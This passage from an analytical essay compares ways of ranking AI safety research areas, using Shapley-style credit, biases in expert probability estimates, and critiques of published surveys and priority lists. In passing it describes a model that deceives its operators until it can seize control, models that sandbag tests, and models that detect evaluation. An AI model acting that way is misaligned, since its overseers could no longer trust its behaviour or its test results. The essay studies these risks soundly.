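Governance overtakes alignment in the middle column, although the assumptions about the dangers and about what governance as a whole could achieve are the same. This happens because the Shapley value considers the areas in random order. If two areas can do the same job, one of them is more likely to come early, before other areas have averted the catastrophe. If both are needed, governance isn't complete until the later of the two has succeeded.

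More parts make the effect larger. With three interchangeable parts, governance gets 9 points, and as the number of parts grows, its total approaches 11, its first-in contribution. If all the parts are needed, the total instead approaches 3, its last-in contribution. An advocate could therefore get governance more credit by presenting the field as many separate bodies of work, each sufficient by itself.

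Splitting an area doesn't change its total credit if its parts avert different catastrophes. Suppose half of the race is between companies and half between states. Domestic rules would help with the race between companies, the stolen model and the unused safe method, while international agreements would help with the race between states and the conflict. Domestic rules then get 4 points and international agreements get 3, which still makes 7. In practice, the two kinds of governance probably work independently in some cases and together in others. A law can make one country's companies protect their models without a treaty, but a treaty to slow development needs domestic laws to enforce it.

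Even a harmless split can change which area ranks first, because broad areas tend to rank high simply by being broad. Alignment leads governance by 8.5 to 7. If we merge alignment, cooperative AI and misuse prevention into "technical safety", the merged area leads governance by 13 to 7. No row includes more than one of these three areas, so merging them only adds up their shares.

### The Banzhaf value

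The Banzhaf value is closely related to the Shapley value, and people have used both to measure voting power. It averages an area's contribution over every set of other areas, weighting each set equally. This equals the area's marginal importance when every other area has an independent 50% chance of success. In the original averting table, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical because no row involves more than two areas.

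After the split, governance keeps its 7 points. If either part suffices, each matters only when the other fails, which happens half the time, so each gets 3.5. If both parts are needed, each matters only when the other succeeds, which also happens half the time, so each again gets 3.5. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves the corresponding result for a participant who copies a resource and then acts as two people. Copying changes the participant's total payment under the Shapley value, but not under the Banzhaf value.

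However, the shares no longer add up to the total:

| | One governance area | Two, either suffices | Two, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance in total | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Alignment | 8.5 | 7.75 | 9.25 |
| Misuse prevention | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cooperative AI | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Sum | 20 | 18 | 22 |

The other areas' values still change, because if there are two kinds of governance, each with a 50% chance of success, and either one is enough, governance as a whole has a 75% chance. Alignment's marginal importance is 10 − 3g, where g is governance's chance of success, so it falls from 8.5 to 7.75. If both kinds are needed, g is 25% and alignment's marginal importance rises to 9.25.

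The protection also works only when an area is split in two. With three interchangeable parts, each matters only when the other two have both failed, which happens a quarter of the time. Each part then gets 7 / 4 = 1.75 points, and governance's total falls to 5.25. The Banzhaf value is therefore a useful check on a single disputed split, but it can't make a ranking independent of the list of areas. It is also a poor basis for a prize fund, because the fund would have 2 points left over in one case and be 2 points short in the other.

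### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen, who showed that the Shapley value is an average of marginal importance, also devised the Owen value, a rule for players who belong to groups. It considers only orders in which the members of each group are next to each other. If domestic rules and international agreements form a group, either can come first, but alignment can never come between them. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (2011) compares such a group to a labour union, whose members bargain together to get a better deal.

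When domestic rules and international agreements are in one group, governance gets 7 points no matter how its parts combine. Alignment gets 8.5, misuse prevention 3 and cooperative AI 1.5, as before the split. The two kinds of governance then divide the 7 points equally because their roles are the same. The total is 20, and advocates gain no points by subdividing their own group.

But somebody has to choose the groups. Suppose either kind of governance suffices, and a foundation has two programmes. Its domestic security programme covers domestic rules and misuse prevention, and its international programme covers international agreements and cooperative AI. If the foundation uses these programmes as the groups, domestic rules get 4.5 points and international agreements get 4.25, for a total of 8.75, which is more than the Shapley value gave them without any groups. The Owen value works well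 if everyone agrees that governance is one area and only its subdivisions are in dispute. If people disagree about the main areas, the same disagreement will come up when they choose the groups.

### Carvings and grants

A funder can avoid most of this problem by comparing individual grants, because a grant's effect doesn't depend on the heading it comes under. In the earlier funding example, a $10 million grant raised governance's chance of success from 20% to 20.3%, which lowered total risk by 0.0246 points.

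Governance can also be described as two areas, either of which is enough on its own. International agreements have a 10% chance of success and domestic rules have an 11.1% chance, so the chance that at least one succeeds is still 20%. If the grant goes to domestic rules, their marginal importance is only 7.38, because in a tenth of futures an international agreement makes them unnecessary. But the same grant raises governance's chance of success by 0.3 points, so it must raise the chance for domestic rules by 0.333 points. Total risk falls by 7.38 × 0.333%, which is again 0.0246 points.

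Simple budget rules give different answers depending on how the areas are divided. Dividing $100 million equally among four areas gives governance $25 million. If governance is split into two areas, there are five areas, and governance gets $40 million in total.

### A car that won't start

So far, the probabilities have stayed fixed while the headings changed. In practice, experts usually see the headings before they estimate the probabilities, and psychologists have found that the headings affect the estimates.

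Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. Students saw a fault tree (a diagram of what can go wrong) for a car that fails to start. They estimated how many of every 100 such failures were due to each cause. One group saw six named causes and a seventh category for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named causes missing. All three groups were told that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

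| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Three causes missing (29 students) | The other three missing (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

If the students had allowed for the missing causes, they would have raised the probability of "all other problems" to 46.8% in one group and 61.1% in the other. Instead, they gave most of the missing probability to the causes still listed. A second study had the same result, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

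The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0%. The 16 who saw a shortened tree gave it 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. The mechanics moved more than 15 of the 38 missing percentage points into "other", while the students moved about 6 of 39. This difference seems more noticeable than Slovic and colleagues imply when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased than people who knew less, but still adjusted too little for missing causes.

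The original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), also tested the reverse change. People thought a problem was more important when its branch was presented as two separate branches.

A list of AI scenarios could have the same effect. If it omits conflict between well-behaved systems, experts may assign most of that scenario's probability to takeover and misuse instead of to "other". The omission alone would then make alignment and misuse prevention look more important and cooperative AI less important.

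### More detail, more probability

Tversky and Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994), arguing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Describing a possibility in more detail, which they call unpacking, tends to raise its judged probability. For example, people think it more likely that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing. Similarly, a scenario seems less likely when the alternatives listed with it are unpacked.

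Tversky and Koehler tested whether people give higher estimates because they take the extra detail as a hint that the researcher considers the event likely. They had each person take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of married couples with that many children. Nobody could think a telephone number was a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect also appeared among doctors at Stanford University who judged a hypothetical emergency patient.

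Estimates for the parts can also add up to too little. In a later experiment, some people estimated the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others estimated the probability of the reverse. The average answers added up to less than 100%. None of these experiments shows that the shorter description gives the better estimate. People given a short description may overlook some possibilities, and people given a longer one may overestimate the possibilities it mentions.

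Unpacking may partly explain why the Delphi panel's 24 probabilities of catastrophic harm add up to more than 210%, since several of the risks had long definitions that named particular dangers. An analyst who attributes the whole excess to overlap could therefore overestimate how often the same event fits several headings.

### A pull towards equal shares

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, by Fox and Clemen (2005), studies a related bias called partition dependence. People seem to start by giving every entry on a list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found the bias in judgments about both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

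Fox and Clemen also considered other explanations for the fault-tree results. Causes listed on the page come to mind more easily, the categories may be ambiguous, and people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. They conclude that these can't fully account for partition dependence.

A question's wording can suggest a partition even when there is no list. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a study in which some people estimated the probability that next Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week. That wording suggests two possibilities, and their answers leaned towards one half. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, and their answers leaned towards one seventh.

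Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of these wording experiments with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most scenarios, but it was weaker than in the original work. The bias seems real, though a funder shouldn't assume it is as large as the early studies suggest.

A simple model of the bias has two parts. If a list has n entries, and w is the weight someone puts on equal shares, then

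stated probability = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × what the person would otherwise believe

If experts divide the running example's 20 points among its six world types and w is 0.3, then 6 points are spread equally, 1 to each type, and only the other 14 reflect the experts' beliefs. Of the conflict's 3 points, 1 comes from the equal spread and 2 come from belief.

Suppose a new list splits the conflict row into three, for trading systems, military systems and systems that run power grids. The list now has eight rows, so each gets 6 / 8 = 0.75 points from the equal spread. The three conflict rows together get 2.25 points from the spread and 2 from belief, for a total of 4.25 instead of 3. Cooperative AI's Shapley value rises from 1.5 to about 2.1. The split would have changed nothing if the probabilities had stayed fixed.

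Clemen and Ulu propose a correction based on a model of this kind in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008). Suppose someone with a w of 0.3 would otherwise give war 10% and misuse 20%. If asked only whether the catastrophe will be misuse, they consider two possibilities, yes and no, and answer 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%. If asked whether it will be war or misuse, they answer 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30% = 36%. Both answers include 15 points from the equal spread, so subtracting the first from the second removes those points and leaves 7% for war. If the organiser does this for every scenario on a complete list, the results add up to 70%, and scaling them up to 100% gives war its 10% again. Such a correction requires more questions, and the evidence that it works is preliminary, but it might be worthwhile for the few probabilities that decide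 a ranking.

### Did the 2020 survey show this bias?

The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers looks like a good candidate for partition dependence. It had five named scenarios and "other", so equal shares would have been 16.7% each, and the means for the named scenarios were all close to that. The respondents also had little confidence in their answers, and the effect is stronger when people know less.

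But the individual answers were far from equal. 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios that little. For the scenario of a single hostile superintelligence, a quarter of the answers were 5% or less and a quarter were 20% or more. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been zero if everyone had given equal shares, and about 28 if the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. Those camps would also have produced equal means, so the means alone can't show whether the list influenced anybody.

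The model gives a rough limit on the bias. With six entries, no answer can be lower than w / 6. Since 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, their w can't have been more than 0.3. The pull towards equal shares may have influenced their answers somewhat, but it can't have produced most of what they said.

Even a w of 0.3 could affect a comparison of research areas. Three of the survey's six entries involved AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave those three a total of 50%, which is also their equal share. Combining them into one entry would have left four entries and reduced that equal share to 25%. A respondent who really believed 50% would then have said 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 50% = 42.5%. A future survey could test this by giving each version of the list to a random half of its respondents.

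### Three lists in one year

One researcher's account of redrawing a personal list of AI threats, published in 2026, shows how quickly a carving can change. In June 2025, after four years of following AI safety, the researcher took about ten minutes to write down four threats:

- a misaligned and highly capable AI agent
- economic disruption
- misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons
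- a world war fought with AI tools

In March 2026 the researcher reduced the list to three for a slide in a lecture to master's students. Economic disruption became part of gradual disempowerment, and war became part of misuse because humans are the source of the danger in both war and misuse. In June the researcher replaced the list with two questions. Does the threat come from humans or from AI systems? Does one actor intend the outcome, or does it result from the actions of many?

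Someone with no opinion about the threats might give each entry on a list an equal share. Deliberate human use of AI, including war, would then get 50% on the June 2025 list and 33% on the March 2026 list. Its share would fall even though the danger had not changed, because the researcher had moved war under another heading.

The two questions from June 2026 rearranged the list and also drew attention to races between AI companies, in which the threat comes from several humans, and to dangers from many interacting AI systems. Governance and cooperative AI would be relevant to these, but the earlier lists had barely mentioned them.

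The researcher also noticed that misuse by individuals and misuse by states or large companies may need opposite remedies. Restricting access to powerful models makes it harder for a terrorist to get one, but it can give a dangerous advantage to a government or company that already has one. A discovery like this should change the averting table. If half of the 2 points for the pandemic turned out to come from a government's own weapons programme, which only governance could have stopped, misuse prevention's Shapley value would fall from 3 to 2 and governance's would rise from 7 to 8. When a ranking changes, it is useful to check whether the change came from new information like this or only from a new heading.

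### A short test

A funder can test a ranking by calculating it again under two other carvings, one for the scenarios and one for the areas.

To test the list of scenarios, the funder divides or merges a few entries and asks for the probabilities again, preferably from different experts, since the original ones may remember their answers. To test the list of areas, the funder splits a broad area into parts that other people treat as separate fields. If it isn't clear whether either part alone would be enough or both are needed, it's best to try both assumptions.

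For the running example, we can use the list with three kinds of conflict and the split between domestic rules and international agreements. The Shapley values are:

| | Original | Conflict in three rows | Governance split, either suffices | Governance split, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Governance in total | 7.0 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Misuse prevention | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
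| Cooperative AI | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Alignment and governance still rank above misuse prevention, and misuse prevention still ranks above cooperative AI. Alignment doesn't keep its lead over governance, so the funder should report the two as tied. The comparison also treats governance as a single area. If both kinds of governance are needed, each gets only 2.8 points, less than misuse prevention.

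The ranking of grants needs its own test. Splitting governance doesn't affect it, but changing the scenario probabilities does. With the costs and success chances from before, $10 million achieves the following:

| | Fall in total risk, original list | With conflict in three rows |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 0.0246 points | 0.0269 points |
| Cooperative AI | 0.0240 points | 0.0340 points |
| Alignment | 0.0188 points | 0.0178 points |
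| Misuse prevention | 0.0144 points | 0.0126 points |

Governance and cooperative AI remain the two best choices, but cooperative AI is now clearly ahead. Before choosing between them, the funder should ask the experts how likely they think the conflict is, both as a single scenario and as three separate forms.

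## Judging published comparisons of research areas

Researchers and funders publish many lists of AI safety priorities, but few of these lists score research areas against one another. None of the lists below includes an averting table, so matching a score to the closest of the earlier measures takes some interpretation.

### Ten areas scored out of ten

An early attempt came from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who had spent two years on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a report written with David Krueger. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas out of 10 for how much contributions to them would help prevent an existential catastrophe. Further scores covered how much a researcher would learn from each area and how neglected it was, including a forecast for 2030. Critch calls the scores "entirely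 subjective". Here are seven of the areas:

| Area | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Holding AI systems and their makers responsible | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making decisions as a group | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
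| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Teaching machines what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The helpfulness score is closest to the marginal effect of extra work, because it concerns what a new contribution would do. It leaves out cost, and it combines how much an area's success would matter with how much extra work would raise the chance of that success.

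The low scores for preference learning and robustness reflect Critch's view that alignment research usually deals with one person and one AI system. Critch expects companies to sell aligned systems widely as soon as they can build them. Society would then change too fast for people to follow, and only other algorithms could hold all these systems to account. Small risks would also accumulate over many uses. For a million operations to have even a 55% chance of all going well, each must be 99.99994% safe.

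Critch thinks computer scientists can help by showing that a rule is feasible before governments want to impose it. A company can easily dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the method needed to meet it is ten years away, but not if the method already exists. In the running example, interpretability would raise governance's chance of success, so some of interpretability's value comes through governance.

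Research on multiple AI systems can still score poorly. Critch gives multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 because he expects companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might learn to cooperate with one another at humanity's expense.

### What Christiano and Shah disputed

Critch argued that one effect of progress in alignment is to bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that alignment has a direct benefit, because if developers can better control what their systems try to do, highly capable systems are less likely to do things nobody wants.

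Critch and Christiano disagree about robustness because they have different views of how companies decide when to release a system. Suppose a company scores its systems out of 10 for reliability and speed. In Critch's view, it releases a system once reliability reaches a fixed level, say 6, so better research only brings the release date forward. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies trade qualities off, for example by releasing a system once the two scores add up to 12. If research then raises reliability from 6 to 8, the company can release a system with a speed of 4 instead of 6, and the public gets a more reliable product. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that one can treat it as the only factor.

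They also disagreed about what happens after alignment succeeds. Christiano expected existing companies and governments to use aligned systems, and expected systems representing individuals to take part in markets and democracies. Critch doubted that giving everyone a more powerful assistant would make society safer, and wanted systems whose fairness and benefits outsiders could check. In an averting table, Christiano would put more futures than Critch in rows where alignment is enough, and fewer in rows where something else is also needed.

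In the running example, 10 of the 20 points remain if alignment succeeds, and governance could remove 8 of them. Someone who expects companies to solve alignment for commercial reasons will therefore care mostly about governance, while someone who doubts that they will also has to count the 10 points that solving alignment would remove.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper on technical safety, questioned the baseline in a similar way. He had estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad alignment failures without extra work by people concerned about the long-term future. He thought he and Critch might agree about how far commercial incentives would help with alignment, but he was much more optimistic than Critch about how governance would go by default.

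Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual conclusions came from unusual estimates of how large the risks were, and asked for arguments about those estimates. The request seems right, because a score of 1 or 8 doesn't show the estimate behind it. Christiano also thought improving institutions directly was among the most important things anyone could do, but that computer scientists weren't the best people to do it. Critch's list covers only research areas in AI, so readers can't tell whether social choice research would still deserve a 7 if other people reformed the institutions.

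### Importance, neglectedness and tractability in dots

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author rated technical research problems in the fifth post of the series Pragmatic AI Safety, giving each problem up to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The four alignment problems were making models honest, making them avoid unnecessary power, getting them to act morally, and automating research in moral philosophy. All four got three dots for both importance and neglectedness. The first three got two dots for tractability and the last got one, so the ratings barely distinguish between them.

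The importance rating is closest to involvement, since problems that bear on many hazards get more dots. Suppose a model plans to deceive its operators until it can seize control. Solving either honesty or power aversion would be enough to prevent this, because an honest model would reveal the plan when asked and a model averse to power wouldn't have made it. Both problems still get full credit, though a funder who has already paid for a reliable solution to one should expect less benefit from solving the other.

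Hendrycks and his co-author considered a possibility that most rankings leave out, that ordinary progress in AI might solve the problem anyway. They found little evidence that more capable models become more honest by default, and warned that dishonesty might even work better for such models. They also asked whether solving each problem would speed up AI development overall.

### The 2025 expert survey

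O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 105 technical research areas in *Expert Survey*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each rated only the areas they knew, about five on average.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about a research area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score.

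| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing for the ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

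Multiplying importance by what $10 million can achieve is the right kind of calculation for a donor, and is similar to the earlier funding example. But an expert can strongly agree that two areas would each significantly reduce risk even if one would reduce it ten times as much as the other. The ranking also depends on how the answers are numbered. If the scale had run from 0 to 4, research on how to evaluate models would have moved ahead of research on how language models reason.

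The importance question is about what happens if an area succeeds, which resembles a first-in contribution, except that respondents had to assume that somebody implements the solutions. In the running example, that assumption takes for granted the work that governance was supposed to do. It would credit alignment with the 3 points for the unused safe method, raising alignment's value from 10 to 13, which is its involvement.

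This is a particular problem for the survey's highest-ranked areas, since six of the top ten are about testing for dangerous abilities. Finding that a model can help design a pathogen prevents no harm unless the company holds the model back or a government forces it to. O'Brien and colleagues left governance out so that they could compare technical work in detail, so their ranking can't show how much the value of these tests depends on governance.

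The areas also overlap. The third-ranked area covers deception, and another in the top ten covers hidden abilities, including those of models that deliberately do badly on tests. Success in one would probably solve part of the other, but respondents rated them separately. Dung and Mai's table of weaknesses that alignment techniques share is closer to what a funder would need to account for this overlap.

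Small differences in the survey's rankings mean little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one more person had given it a 3, the area would have fallen to joint fourth. The survey is also a weak guide to existential risk because its threshold for severe harm is low.

Still, all the areas concerning interactions between several AI systems ranked in the top 30, which supports Critch's complaint that research on single systems isn't enough. The survey also identified work that experts considered important but too large for a $10 million grant, so a funder with $500 million might rank the areas quite differently. Controlling access to AI systems, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability.

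### Security priorities in 2026

Policy and technical work appear side by side in a ranking by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*. The paper comes mainly from the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, and covers 68 projects for protecting AI systems and defending against AI-enabled attacks. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society rated each project's importance, and seven others rated the effort it would take. The researchers then counted existing efforts on each project and calculated

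cost-effectiveness = importance / [effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

The two rankings are very different. Only one project, developing ways to audit the security of AI companies and systems, was in the top ten of both.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Hardware that protects models while they run | 42.73 | 0.02 |
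| Auditing methods | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for simulated attacks | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public collection of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The experts rated protective hardware almost five times as important as the collection of resources, but only about a hundredth as cost-effective. A reader who saw only one of the rankings would misunderstand what the experts thought.

The experts rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in their scoring guide. This allows for very large differences in importance, but the averages depend heavily on how many experts gave a 5. A project that ten experts all rated 4 would score 10. One that three of them rated 5 and seven rated 3 would score 30.7, although its average on the original scale is lower.

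The "+ 1" in the formula stands for the new project, so the value is split equally between it and the existing efforts. Gekker and colleagues call this a counterfactual adjustment, but it is an equal split, which the Shapley value also gives when contributors are interchangeable. Under this formula, the third team in the earlier vaccine example would get credit for a third of the vaccine's full value, even though it raised the chance of success by only 12.5 percentage points. The formula can also give too little credit. A system for sharing reports of attacks may be nearly useless until enough companies join, so the company that brings it to that size adds much more than an equal share.

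The formula also leaves out overlap between projects. A deterrence strategy, protective hardware and a tamper-proof module for storing a model's weights could all prevent the same theft, and all three rank in the top ten for importance. If the module made theft impossible, threatening thieves with sanctions would add little, though the threat might still deter sabotage.

Irregular sells auditing and simulated attacks, and both did well on cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. But Irregular's researchers helped design the study, so it would be worth repeating with a different team.

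### Priorities without scores

Other groups publish priorities without scoring them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, draws on a May meeting with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient. The 2026 edition made resilience a separate heading because attempts to prevent harm had proved insufficient. This reasoning accounts for overlap, since preparing for failures is worth more when prevention is likely to fail.

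The consensus excludes policy research, though Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For instance, they consider the science of protecting children from AI-generated abuse images fairly mature and see adoption as the main obstacle. This resembles the running example, in which a safe method goes unused. More technical research may achieve little there without governance, but readers can't use the list of priorities to compare the two.

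Funders' calls for proposals are closer to marginal rankings, because they concern what a funder wants to pay for next. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 technical areas. It starred eight favourites, including stress tests of alignment methods, and set a higher bar for three others, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It acknowledged that its categories overlapped and that its choices favoured areas its staff knew. It had a separate call for governance, so the stars don't show whether it preferred technical work to governance work.

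Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out three aims without ranking them: understanding misalignment, finding tests and remedies that work in new situations, and overseeing systems that surpass human abilities or interact with one another in ways people can't easily check. One of its questions is when interactions between agents make individual misalignment better or worse. The answer would help researchers judge which conflicts between AI systems could be prevented by alignment and which would need cooperative AI.

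### Questions to ask about a ranking

A reader should first check the baseline, including its date. O'Brien and colleagues finished collecting answers in March 2025, when testing for dangerous abilities looked like one of the best uses of $10 million. By July 2026, Casper and colleagues were warning that some models could tell when someone was testing them. For this reason, the company Apollo Research had concluded that its tests of one Claude model couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment. Better tests may be even more important now, but the same money may buy less progress on them.

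If scores have to sum to 100%, a topic's share also depends on how many areas it is split into. None of the scored rankings above has this requirement, but a funder can introduce the problem by turning scores into budget shares. Suppose a funder divided money among the 15 most promising areas in the 2025 survey in proportion to their scores. The three areas about interacting AI systems would together get 19%. If the survey had listed them as one area with the same average score, they would get 7%. The funder should therefore check how the shares change under another reasonable division of the areas before using them.

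Readers most need to know how much an area's score would change if another area succeeded. In the running example, governance's value falls from 11 points to 3 if the other three areas succeed. A survey could measure this with only 20 more questions about importance, by asking experts to rate each of its top five areas again under the assumption that researchers had solved one of the other four, taking each in turn. If the scores barely changed, a reader could trust the original ranking more.

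Finally, a reader should ask whether the ranking includes cost. The 2026 Delphi study doesn't, since Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk was but not how easily anyone could reduce it. If a ranking includes cost, the amount should be close to what the reader can spend. A score for $10 million over two years is useful to a medium-sized foundation, but it won't help a government decide whether to build secure data centres or a student decide which field to enter.
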